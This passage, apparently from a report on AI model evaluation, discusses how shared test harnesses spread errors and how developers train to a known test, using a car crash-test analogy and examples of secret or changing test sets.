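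### Shared mistakes and training to the test

If every outside tester uses the same harness and judge, their results will share any errors these introduce. The government institutes' joint exercises found faulty tasks that would have misled any laboratory that used them. Agreement between a developer and an outside tester is therefore much stronger evidence when they use different judges or different items to estimate the same quantity. A testing body could keep one standard protocol for its published rankings and regularly check those rankings with a second, independently written protocol.

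A single important test also encourages developers to train for it. In 2012, for example, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a crash test that struck the front corner on the driver's side, and carmakers strengthened their cars to pass. Four years later the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one did well enough for a good rating on that side.

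The usual defence is to keep test items secret. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation reports leading scores only on tasks it has not made public. A new NIST programme also tests models on data they have not seen. It will begin with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

Test items are hard to keep secret when the model is commercial, because the tester normally has to send them to the developer's servers. Epoch AI describes a related dilemma with open models, where the developer's own service is the best reference for how the model should perform, but other hosts often give better guarantees about the security of private data. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the items, and the tester can replace some of them each round.

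Even if a test were kept perfectly secret, a developer could still train on requests that resemble it. The carmakers didn't need secret information because they knew which corner of the car the institute would hit. Testers can sometimes change the kind of test without warning, as the institute did, such as by switching from single harmful requests to long conversations. If a model keeps its lead after such a change, that is better evidence of safety than a repeat of its old score.
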